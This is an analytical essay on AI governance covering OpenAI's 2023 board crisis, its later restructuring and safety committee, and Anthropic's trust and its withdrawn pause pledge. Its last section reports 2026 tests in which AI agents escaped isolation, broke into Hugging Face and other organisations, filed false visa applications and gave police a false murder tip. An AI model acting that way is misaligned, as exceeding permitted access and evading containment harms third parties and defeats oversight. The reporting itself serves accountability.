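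Altman denied the central accusation under oath, testifying that "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He called himself an honest and trustworthy businessman, attributed the conflict to misunderstandings and criticised how the board had handled his removal. He also said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations. California Insider reported him as saying that he had returned at the board's invitation because he cared about the mission and the people.

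Some of the evidence allows an innocent reading. A chief executive may not tell the board about a launch because he doesn't expect it to matter, and a manager who keeps changing his mind will tell different people different things. An innocent reading is less plausible for the GPT-4 committee, because Altman allegedly reported three approvals when there had been only one. He could still have been mistaken about the number, and one would need to know what the committee had told him to tell a mistake from a lie.

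There were also personal conflicts within the board. Shortly before the crisis, Toner had co-written a research paper that described how ChatGPT's release had pushed competitors to speed up or get around their own safety reviews. Aprill and colleagues believe the paper caused a prominent conflict. Altman's defenders can argue that directors who were already at odds with him assumed the worst about his ambiguous behaviour. This is plausible for Toner and Sutskever, but it does not explain why D'Angelo, who remained on the board after Altman's return, voted to remove him.

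People who knew the company well backed Altman, including Murati, nearly all the staff, OpenAI safety researcher Joshua Achiam, and Taylor, the new chair. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) lists Taylor among the trial's witnesses. Taylor joined the board after the disputed events, so his support is better evidence of how Altman behaved later than of what Altman told the previous directors.

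Shear denied in November 2023 that the board had removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. His denial carries some weight, because the directors had appointed him and he had asked them for their reasons. It also fits the account of Toner, who rejected the idea that a technical advance had scared the directors. Press reports at the time had suggested that they were alarmed by Q*, an OpenAI research project on mathematical reasoning. The best-supported explanation is that the directors stopped trusting what Altman told them and thought he had misled them on subjects including safety. The New York Times reported that some directors also thought he was too focused on expansion, which may have made them less willing to give him the benefit of the doubt.

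The nearest thing to an official finding came from the internal investigation by two lawyers from the firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the lawyers' conclusion that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal". He rejoined the board, and three new directors were appointed: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the delivery company Instacart.

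The finding favours Altman, but its wording is narrow. A board that may dismiss a chief executive without cause does not have to show that his conduct made dismissal necessary, so the directors could have been entitled to remove Altman even if the lawyers were right that they did not have to. The finding also does not establish that Altman was always candid, since it is compatible with his having misled the board in ways that the lawyers thought called for a lesser response.

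A full report might have resolved this, but OpenAI did not release one. The New Yorker found that many employees and executives had expected a written report. Altman recalled that the directors who joined later had received oral briefings on the investigation, but a person involved disputed this. Those directors shared responsibility for supervising Altman, and if the other person is right, some of them may have relied on the investigation's conclusion without knowing the evidence for it. Either way, outsiders cannot tell whether the lawyers looked into the GPT-4 approvals or the claim about skipping a safety review.

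Some employees also worried about the new directors' expertise. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that the newcomers lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they replaced.

### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

Most of the sworn evidence about the events of November 2023 comes from a lawsuit Musk filed in 2024 over OpenAI's charitable mission. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, accused Altman, Brockman and the company of abandoning that mission to enrich insiders, and accused Microsoft of helping them. According to RTÉ, he wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay about $150 billion to an OpenAI nonprofit, and Altman and Brockman to be removed from their posts. He also wanted the court to undo the restructuring of October 2025. As OpenAI's *Our structure* explains, that change turned the for-profit arm into a public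 benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control.

OpenAI answered that Musk had known about the plan for a for-profit company and had wanted to control it himself. It also argued that Musk, who owned the AI developer xAI, was trying to harm a competitor. Even if they were correct, these arguments about Musk's motives would not make the former directors' testimony false.

The removal came up at the trial because Musk's lawyers needed to show that the nonprofit had lost control of its company. McCauley's testimony supported the claim that the board could not get reliable information from Altman, and the events of the five days supported the claim that board members could not dismiss him without losing their own seats. If both were true, the board could do little to protect the mission, despite its legal power to do so.

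In May 2026, after three weeks of evidence, the jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. A claim brought after the legal time limit fails whether or not it is true.

The verdict therefore did not determine whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, whether Altman had lied to the directors or made a false statement to Murati about a safety review, or whether the board had been right to remove him. A timely lawsuit might not have settled the questions about Altman and the board either, because the jurors would have been deciding what had happened to a charity's purpose and assets. They could have found for either side without deciding how candid Altman had been in 2023.

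## What the OpenAI crisis showed about boards as a safety check

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but three of the four who used it lost their seats within days. The trial that produced most of the sworn evidence ended without a ruling on why this happened. There are four main explanations, which overlap but call for different reforms: financial interests overrode the board's safety mandate; the directors mishandled a dispute about Altman's honesty; employees and Microsoft rightly stopped an unaccountable board; or a board has little real authority when staff can leave and funding and computing power can be withdrawn.

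### Money against a mandate

In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, an opinion article for The Economist, Toner and McCauley (2024), two of the directors who lost their seats, concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and called for government regulation. They recalled joining the board cautiously optimistic that OpenAI's structure could become a blueprint for responsible development. They stood by their decision to remove Altman, as Business Insider reported, and wrote that his behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols.

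Their argument has three premises: that the directors had a duty to put the mission before profit, that they dismissed Altman because he was preventing them from fulfilling that duty, and that people with money at stake reversed the decision. OpenAI's founding documents support the first premise. Accounts of what Altman told the board about safety reviews give some support to the second, though he denies deceiving the directors.

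The premise about money is the weakest, because nobody has shown that the reversal would have failed without the pending share sale. The sale gave employees a reason to want Altman back, but they may also have had other motives.

### A dispute about honesty, badly handled

Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, answered Toner and McCauley in The Economist. They said the law firm WilmerHale had interviewed dozens of people, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and found that the decision to fire Altman "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". They also said Altman had been highly forthcoming during six months of almost daily contact. Both men were defending a chief executive they had chosen to keep and an investigation they had overseen. OpenAI has not released a full report that would let others check the finding.

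Honesty and safety are also harder to separate than their reply suggests. A director who can't trust the chief executive's account of a safety review has lost a way of checking safety, even if she doesn't think any product is dangerous. WilmerHale's finding is therefore evidence that the directors weren't trying to stop a dangerous model, but it is compatible with Toner and McCauley's complaint about oversight.

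On this explanation, the board failed because of how it acted. A commentary from IMD, a business school, described "desperate amateurishness" in a week of firing, rehiring and two interim chief executives. The directors gave no examples of Altman's alleged dishonesty, and they replaced the first interim chief executive after she tried to bring Altman back. If they had explained the decision properly and chosen a successor who supported it, they might have kept enough of the staff.

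The directors had some reason to be secretive. A warning would have given Altman time to organise his supporters, and much of the evidence came from people who worked under him. Sharing the evidence also might not have changed many minds. Mira Murati had herself complained to the board about Altman, and she still wanted him back.

### Employees and Microsoft as a check on the directors

The outcome looks better to people who think the board was the greater danger. Four people dismissed the head of a very valuable company and refused to explain themselves, and no one else could vote them out. Employees expressed this view most clearly in their letter demanding that the board resign. The signatories knew the company well, and advocates of independent oversight usually agree that overseers should also be accountable to someone.

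The board was not entirely unaccountable, however. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware charity, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). An attorney general could have taken the directors to court if they had breached their duties, but was very unlikely to do so within the five days of the crisis.

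The main problem with this defence is that the people who checked the board had no duty to those beneficiaries. Microsoft's directors answer to Microsoft's shareholders, and employees may act in their own interest. Microsoft and the employees may have been right about Altman, but their success shows only that they had more bargaining power than the board.

### Authority over a company that can leave

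Microsoft had no place in the chain of legal control that Aprill and colleagues traced, but its offer to hire Altman and other OpenAI staff helped undo the board's decision to fire him. If a railway's managers leave, its directors still control the track. An AI developer's directors may be left with very little to control if its staff leave, because the company depends on researchers whom rivals want to hire and on computing power that often belongs to someone else.

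Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen takes a similar view of OpenAI's present structure. He called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no sign that it had ever made the business follow the nonprofit's values (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The board arguably tried to do so when it dismissed Altman, but its failure supports Weissman's point.

Still, the directors' legal authority gave them some bargaining power, although the other side had more because it could withhold more. Altman returned without his board seat and accepted an investigation of his conduct, while Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to remove him, stayed on the board. Altman would not have needed to make these concessions if the directors had been powerless.

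### What a better prepared board would have changed

The four explanations lead to different predictions about what would have happened if the directors had gathered their documents in advance, agreed on a successor, explained their reasons to the staff on the first day and obtained Microsoft's promise to keep supplying computing power.

| Explanation | Prediction for a prepared board | Evidence that would test it |
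|---|---|---|
| Money overrode the mandate | It still loses while the share sale is at stake | Whether employees with few shares were slower to sign the letter |
| The board was secretive and unprepared | It keeps most of the staff, and Altman stays out | Whether other boards that explained a founder's dismissal kept their staff |
| Employees and Microsoft were a proper check | It wins if its evidence is convincing and loses if not | Whether employees who saw the evidence changed their minds |
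| Legal authority is empty | It loses however good its evidence, unless Microsoft's promise holds and the staff have nowhere else to go | Whether boards do better when staff and suppliers have fewer alternatives |

Researchers can test these predictions only indirectly, because the events of November 2023 can't be repeated. OpenAI presumably has records of who owned shares, but about 97% of employees signed the letter, and the roughly 25 who didn't are too few for a useful comparison. The order in which people signed might be more useful. Employees who read the 2026 testimony also had years of later experience with Altman, so it is hard to tell what changed their minds. Comparisons with other companies are more promising, but few combine a charity's board, a popular founder and a partner ready to hire the whole staff.

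A single failure can refute the claim that the power to dismiss the chief executive makes a board a sufficient safeguard, but it cannot show how often boards fail. OpenAI's board was also in an unusually weak position, because three directors had left and a large share sale was pending. Toner and McCauley's claim that self-governance is unreliable needs less evidence than the claim that it never works, but it still depends on profit having caused the failure. Their call for regulation needs further argument, because a board's failure does not show that a government agency would do better.

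### A committee with the chief executive on it

OpenAI responded to the crisis first by changing its directors and then by creating a new board committee. On 28 May 2024, two days after Toner and McCauley's article appeared, OpenAI (2024) announced the Safety and Security Committee, which could only make recommendations to the full board. Taylor chaired it, and the other members were D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, so the chief executive would be reviewing his own decisions about safety.

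OpenAI soon strengthened the committee. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June, and Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined when OpenAI appointed him to the board. In September 2024, Altman left the committee and Kolter became its chair. Jay Peters of The Verge wrote that managers would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and that it would share authority with the full board to delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with any safety concerns.

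### The attorneys general's conditions

The largest change was to OpenAI's legal form. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reports that the failed dismissal set off the company's effort to restructure. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, says the original proposal of December 2024 would have separated the charity entirely from the business and given the charity no explicit role in AI safety. Under that proposal, no nonprofit board could have dismissed OpenAI's chief executive.

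Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had already begun a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser for it. By her account, OpenAI dropped the separation after she and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, pressed it to. In October 2025 both agreed not to object to a revised plan under which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation.

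The fullest version of the conditions is a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Department of Justice (2025). Delaware's list is much the same. The main terms are:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
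- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but may attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.
- Within a year, at least one other Foundation director must also stay off the company's board.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission.

The committee can therefore halt a release, as can the company's own managers and directors, but the two attorneys general cannot under these terms. They receive notices and meet regularly with OpenAI, and disputes under the memorandum go to a court in San Francisco. The Foundation's control is not permanent, because it depends on a special class of shares that the Foundation's directors may decide to give up.

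The conditions mostly give the board more legal authority, and the 2023 board already had plenty. They require directors to ignore shareholders' profits when safety is at issue, but employees still own shares and can leave. The conditions would help most if a future conflict were about who had the right to decide.

They may also help with unreliable information, through a less prominent term that lets the Foundation ask for access to the company's models, research and employees when it reasonably needs them. If the two sides disagree, the Foundation's board decides what it needs. The committee could use this access to question the people who ran a safety test instead of relying on an executive's summary. In the case of GPT-4, the directors reportedly relied on what Altman told them about the approvals. The chair's right to attend meetings would not solve this problem, because a chief executive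 who misleads the company's directors will also mislead a chair who receives the same papers.

### Nine directors on both boards

Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company it controls, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment that critics of the restructuring made on the agreement's first anniversary. In July 2026 the Foundation announced two new directors, the bank executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards.

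The two exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment research at OpenAI. Christiano joined the Foundation's board on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline for a second director who is not on the company's board. He also joined the safety committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had joined both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer at the company. The Report Card's critics accept that his appointment met the minimum requirement.

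The overlap extends to the committee. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reported that three of its four members in late 2025, all but Kolter, were also on the company's board. If those three stayed when Christiano arrived, company directors still hold three of the five seats, enough to outvote Kolter and Christiano.

The overlap between the Foundation's and the company's boards should not matter in principle, since the company's directors must also put the mission first on questions of safety. But it is hard to tell what a director had in mind when voting, and a director who approved a launch date at one board meeting may be reluctant to halt it at another. The Foundation also owns a large part of the company, so even a director who serves only the Foundation governs a charity whose wealth depends on OpenAI's success.

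Some directors have further interests. The Report Card lists Altman, Greg Brockman and D'Angelo as owning personal stakes in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement. It does not show that these holdings influenced a decision about safety. The Report Card is also partisan, and its claims need checking. It states as fact that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that OpenAI disputes this. It also claims that the California memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource the committee properly, but the memorandum contains no such term, only the Foundation's general right to resources from the company.

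### No known use of the power to halt

There is no publicly known case of the committee halting a release. After the restructuring, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask for a delay until OpenAI had put certain safeguards in place. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope. Jain's remarks, as quoted there and in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, don't mention the committee. OpenAI also paused some of its training that summer, but its account of the pause doesn't specify who decided,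 saying only that "we" did so.

These decisions are evidence that OpenAI will sometimes accept a delay, which counts in favour of self-regulation, but they reveal little about the committee. Its members may have demanded the delays in private, managers may have delayed because they expected the committee to refuse, or the committee may have played no part. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and frank discussion, but it also keeps outsiders from telling a strong committee from an idle one. If the committee ever overruled Altman, its members would have to explain themselves to the staff better than the board did in 2023.

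OpenAI dismissed three employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in the autumn. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote to the committee and two other internal bodies that their abrupt firing had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and work with outside experts. Two of the three had helped investigate that summer's break-in by OpenAI's agents at the company Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI answered the letter with an internal memo and a public statement. The three had an interest in defending themselves, and their letter alone can't establish why OpenAI fired them. But if they are right about the effect on their colleagues, the committee will learn less about safety problems, whatever its formal rights to information.

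The attorneys general have been more visibly active. Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026, and OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information. Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported a subpoena from Delaware in November. An attorney general with a subpoena does not have to rely on what the chief executive chooses to disclose, as the directors did in 2023. But the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) ties that subpoena to an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and does not cite the 2025 agreement, so the subpoena is better evidence of the state's ordinary powers than of the new conditions.

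### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to solve the same problem by giving power over its board to people outside the company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would own no shares in the company and would choose their own successors. Trustees have included Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action and Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Christiano was an original trustee and left in 2024 to work for the government.

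The trustees cannot halt a release, but they can elect directors who might. This puts them one step further from the decision than OpenAI's committee. Their advantage is that they do not have to defend their own business decisions or worry about the price of their shares. The table applies the three questions to the trust and to each of OpenAI's overseers.

| Checker | Who appoints and pays it | What it can see | What it can compel |
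|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board in 2023 | The directors chose new members | Company records and what managers reported | The chief executive's dismissal |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation, most of whose directors also govern the company | Managers' briefings, plus models and staff if the Foundation asks for access | Extra safeguards or a halt to a release |
| The attorneys general | State voters elect them and the states fund them, but the Foundation covers some of California's review costs | Notices, regular meetings and documents under subpoena | Nothing directly on a release, but they can go to court |
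| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees choose their successors | Notice of major corporate changes | The election of a majority of directors |

The trust has not publicly faced a conflict like OpenAI's, so nobody knows whether the directors it elects would dismiss a popular chief executive, or whether employees and suppliers of computing power would accept the decision. The trust may also be less legally secure than it looks. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Since the stock market listing, the seven co-founders have controlled 50.1% of the vote. That share alone might not be enough to change the trust, but the trustees would have to consider it in any dispute with the founders.

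## Anthropic's pledge to pause and its withdrawal

Anthropic's directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust have input into the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the policy's first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, arguing that a company that pauses alone could make the world less safe.

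### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic (2023) built the policy from if-then rules: if a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place. It called the levels AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and modelled them loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Its model at the time, Claude 2, was at ASL-2, meaning that it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. By catastrophe, Anthropic meant harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example with a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help.

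Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights well enough that hackers without state backing were unlikely to steal them. Before deploying one, it had to have experts try to get seriously dangerous help from the model and fail.

A model can become dangerous between tests, so Anthropic planned for an early warning. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which measures the computing power used to train a model and also counts improvements in training methods. It aimed to set the warning level about sixfold below the real threshold. A model just short of the warning level at one test could grow at most fourfold by the next, so it would trigger the warning before reaching the threshold.

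If a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards were ready, training could continue. If they weren't, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could resume if it found the test too cautious, but only after writing a better one and updating the policy. If the danger was real, the pause would last until the safeguards were in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop.

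The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen these rules substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would then consult governments and make its case in public. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" its rules and called the pause commitment perhaps their most notable aspect.

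In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed several lapses in following its own rules during their first year. One round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. The reasoning is sensible, and Anthropic volunteered the information, but the same company wrote the rule, found the breach, judged how much it mattered and then relaxed the rule.

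### Version 3.0 against the original

The table compares the 2023 text with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

| Subject | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind | Pause training or delay release | Delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| Existing safeguards | ASL-2 in force, ASL-3 in preparation | Keep the ASL-3 protections or improve them |
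| Future safeguards | Define the next level before training a model at the current one | Recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone |
| Planning | Finances that can support a pause | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals |
| Reporting | Publish test results where possible | A Risk Report on all public models every three to six months |
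| Outside review | Outside experts help to design tests | Public review of a Risk Report, in narrow circumstances |

The two remaining promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

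That leaves out what is probably the most dangerous case, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case. Version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, of April 2026, made clear that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. It did pause some training later that year, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, still has the appendix on competitors.

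Anthropic dropped other commitments too. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that protecting model weights against state-level hackers is now only a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic also removed a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to develop a case explaining how it had reduced the resulting risks to acceptable levels.

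Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks after announcing, on 10 February 2026, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it but that crossing it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. The timing makes the removal look like a retreat from a threshold the company was about to reach. It also fits Anthropic's explanation that nobody could measure such thresholds well enough to build rules on them, and the company had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it placed the model below the threshold.

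The Risk Reports are a real addition. They cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and must explain why the company thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. If the explanation relies heavily on the risks that rivals already impose, the board and the trust must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they receive an almost complete copy and publish their opinion. Anthropic selects them, though since April 2026 the trust has had to approve its choice and can request a review itself. These rules are better on independence and access than anything in the 2023 text. But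 a reviewer who finds the risk unacceptable can only say so, and cannot require Anthropic to act.

### Why Anthropic gave up the pledge

Anthropic's main argument is that a promise to pause whatever others do could increase the risk it was meant to reduce. The danger to the public depends on every developer's models. If a careful company stops and the others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company loses its influence and its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This is the problem of the race model, except that here the company's motive may be entirely public-spirited. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

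Anthropic (2026), in its announcement of the new version, added that the old policy had made promises that one company might be unable to keep. The higher levels implied security against the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report on protecting model weights had called "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined those levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

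The thresholds had also proved much vaguer than the company expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, but a pause based on such uncertain evidence would probably not have persuaded rivals or governments to follow. Williams and Freund write that the old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would be very costly.

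Anthropic withdrew the pledge in the same week as its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to competition, and Anthropic's explanation does not mention the Pentagon, so the timing alone is poor evidence of a link. Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI, called Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon admirable but titled the same issue *The end of voluntary pauses*.

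### A promise its author can rewrite

Critics reply that the pledge mattered only when Anthropic would rather not keep it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post. One commenter objected that nobody has committed to pausing under some condition "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Both sides invoke Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. This worked because his sailors had orders to ignore him if he asked to be released. Anthropic's board, by contrast, could change the pledge whenever it liked, provided that it consulted the trust and published the new text.

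Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such policies to change a great deal, and that his earlier writing on them had included escape clauses for a race with less careful developers. He accepted that the policy had led many people to believe it bound the company, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. The commenter recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

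The policy's text supports the critics' account of the 2023 version and Anthropic's account of later ones. The original exception covered only an extreme emergency, and a footnote on measuring risk added that other companies' dangerous models did not justify Anthropic's being dangerous. The second version, of October 2024, contained a much wider exception, also in a footnote. Williams and Freund recount that Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, though it would then press the US government to act. The opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and readers had to consult the footnotes to learn that this commitment depended on what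 competitors did.

The pledge had some effect. Anthropic credits it with forcing the company to develop classifiers, programs that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic is praising its own policy here, but a costly safeguard is better evidence than a statement of intent. The classifiers count against the view of Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing (AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*). Khlaaf also complained that the policy had always neglected everyday harms in favour of future catastrophes, but that criticism concerns the policy's scope and would apply equally if Anthropic had kept the pledge.

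Anthropic kept the pledge while compliance was manageable. It says that it met the ASL-3 requirements at reasonable cost, but it dropped the stricter ones before they took effect. It also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused and careless rivals pulled ahead, had "not yet arisen". Anthropic foresaw pressure to break its promise and withdrew it before that pressure came. This was more honest than breaking the promise later, but it protected the public no better.

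Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and later accepted it, because they thought openly withdrawing the pledge was better than keeping a rule that Anthropic would not have followed. But they also saw a loss, because a company that stops work at great expense sends a warning that others may believe, whereas a Risk Report in which it admits a high risk and then justifies a release is unlikely to get the same attention.

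### Clauses that refer to one another

Other developers had made similar exceptions earlier. According to *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects*, a critical blog post by andreisavine, Google DeepMind rewrote its framework in February 2025 so that any pause would depend on adoption across the industry. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that let it lower its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To use the clause, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

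OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's version 3.0 in one respect. OpenAI must keep full safeguards unless it can point to something a rival has done that justifies lowering them, whereas Anthropic has to delay only if it has evidence about its rivals that would justify doing so.

Each of these clauses is reasonable for a company that considers itself more careful than its rivals, but together they make each company's precautions depend on the others'. No company has an excuse to relax while all of them are strict, but if one does, the rest may follow, and all of them can then cite the same clause. To stay strict, they need to know what their rivals are doing, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions for a delay apply. An outside body with access to every developer could supply that information.

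### Rules for every competitor

If a pause by one company is useless or harmful because others carry on, a pause helps only when the others stop too. Promises cannot secure that while each company can rewrite its own. Competition is therefore a better argument for rules that no company can drop on its own than for self-regulation. Anthropic reached much the same conclusion in version 3.0, which said that the best way to carry out its recommendations was probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments were adequate. Williams and Freund think that Anthropic's lobbying falls short of what this reasoning calls for. Karnofsky considered sufficient regulation unlikely, but its likelihood depends partly on what a leading developer itself campaigns for.

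The argument does not show that the rules would be good. It also faces an objection from Karnofsky's earlier writing, quoted in the LessWrong discussion, that enforcement covering only some developers could put the responsible ones at a disadvantage in a "global technology race". A law that binds only American companies would recreate Anthropic's problem between countries.

How serious this is depends on the size of the lead and the length of the delay. Suppose three American developers are level and their nearest foreign rival is four months behind. If one of the three stops for two months, it falls behind the other two. If a law stops all three for two months, they remain two months ahead of the foreign rival. A six-month stop would put the rival in front. National rules therefore allow a longer delay than any single company could take alone without falling behind, but not an unlimited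 one. Many rules, such as a duty to admit an auditor or report an accident, also cause little delay. A government can apply its rules to foreign models sold in its own market, though not to those a foreign developer trains and uses at home.

Anthropic says countries should harmonise their rules, including the standard of evidence they demand, to avoid a race to the bottom. A long pause would probably require such an agreement. Even a strict American law might not trigger Anthropic's promise to match its rivals' precautions. That promise requires strong evidence about all competitors with highly capable models, so one foreign developer without safeguards would release the company from it.

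## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and who investigated them

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. These cases show how quickly each developer noticed its failure, whom it told and what it changed, so they are better evidence of how developers behave when something goes wrong than promises about future models.

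In the largest case, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves with software tools, and OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but they exchanged messages, went online and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

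Three of Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations during similar tests. The OECD incident database entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the breaches to misconfigured test environments. The models mistook the real systems for part of a simulation, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*.

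A later Anthropic case involved false submissions rather than a break-in. One of Anthropic's test models sent the US State Department 20 visa applications through a public web form, and a model also gave Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. A State Department official told Curi, Caputo and Fried that the department had processed none of the applications and that its systems were never compromised (*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026).

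### Detection took longer than disclosure

| Incident | Event | Developer knew | Disclosure | Who disclosed first | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
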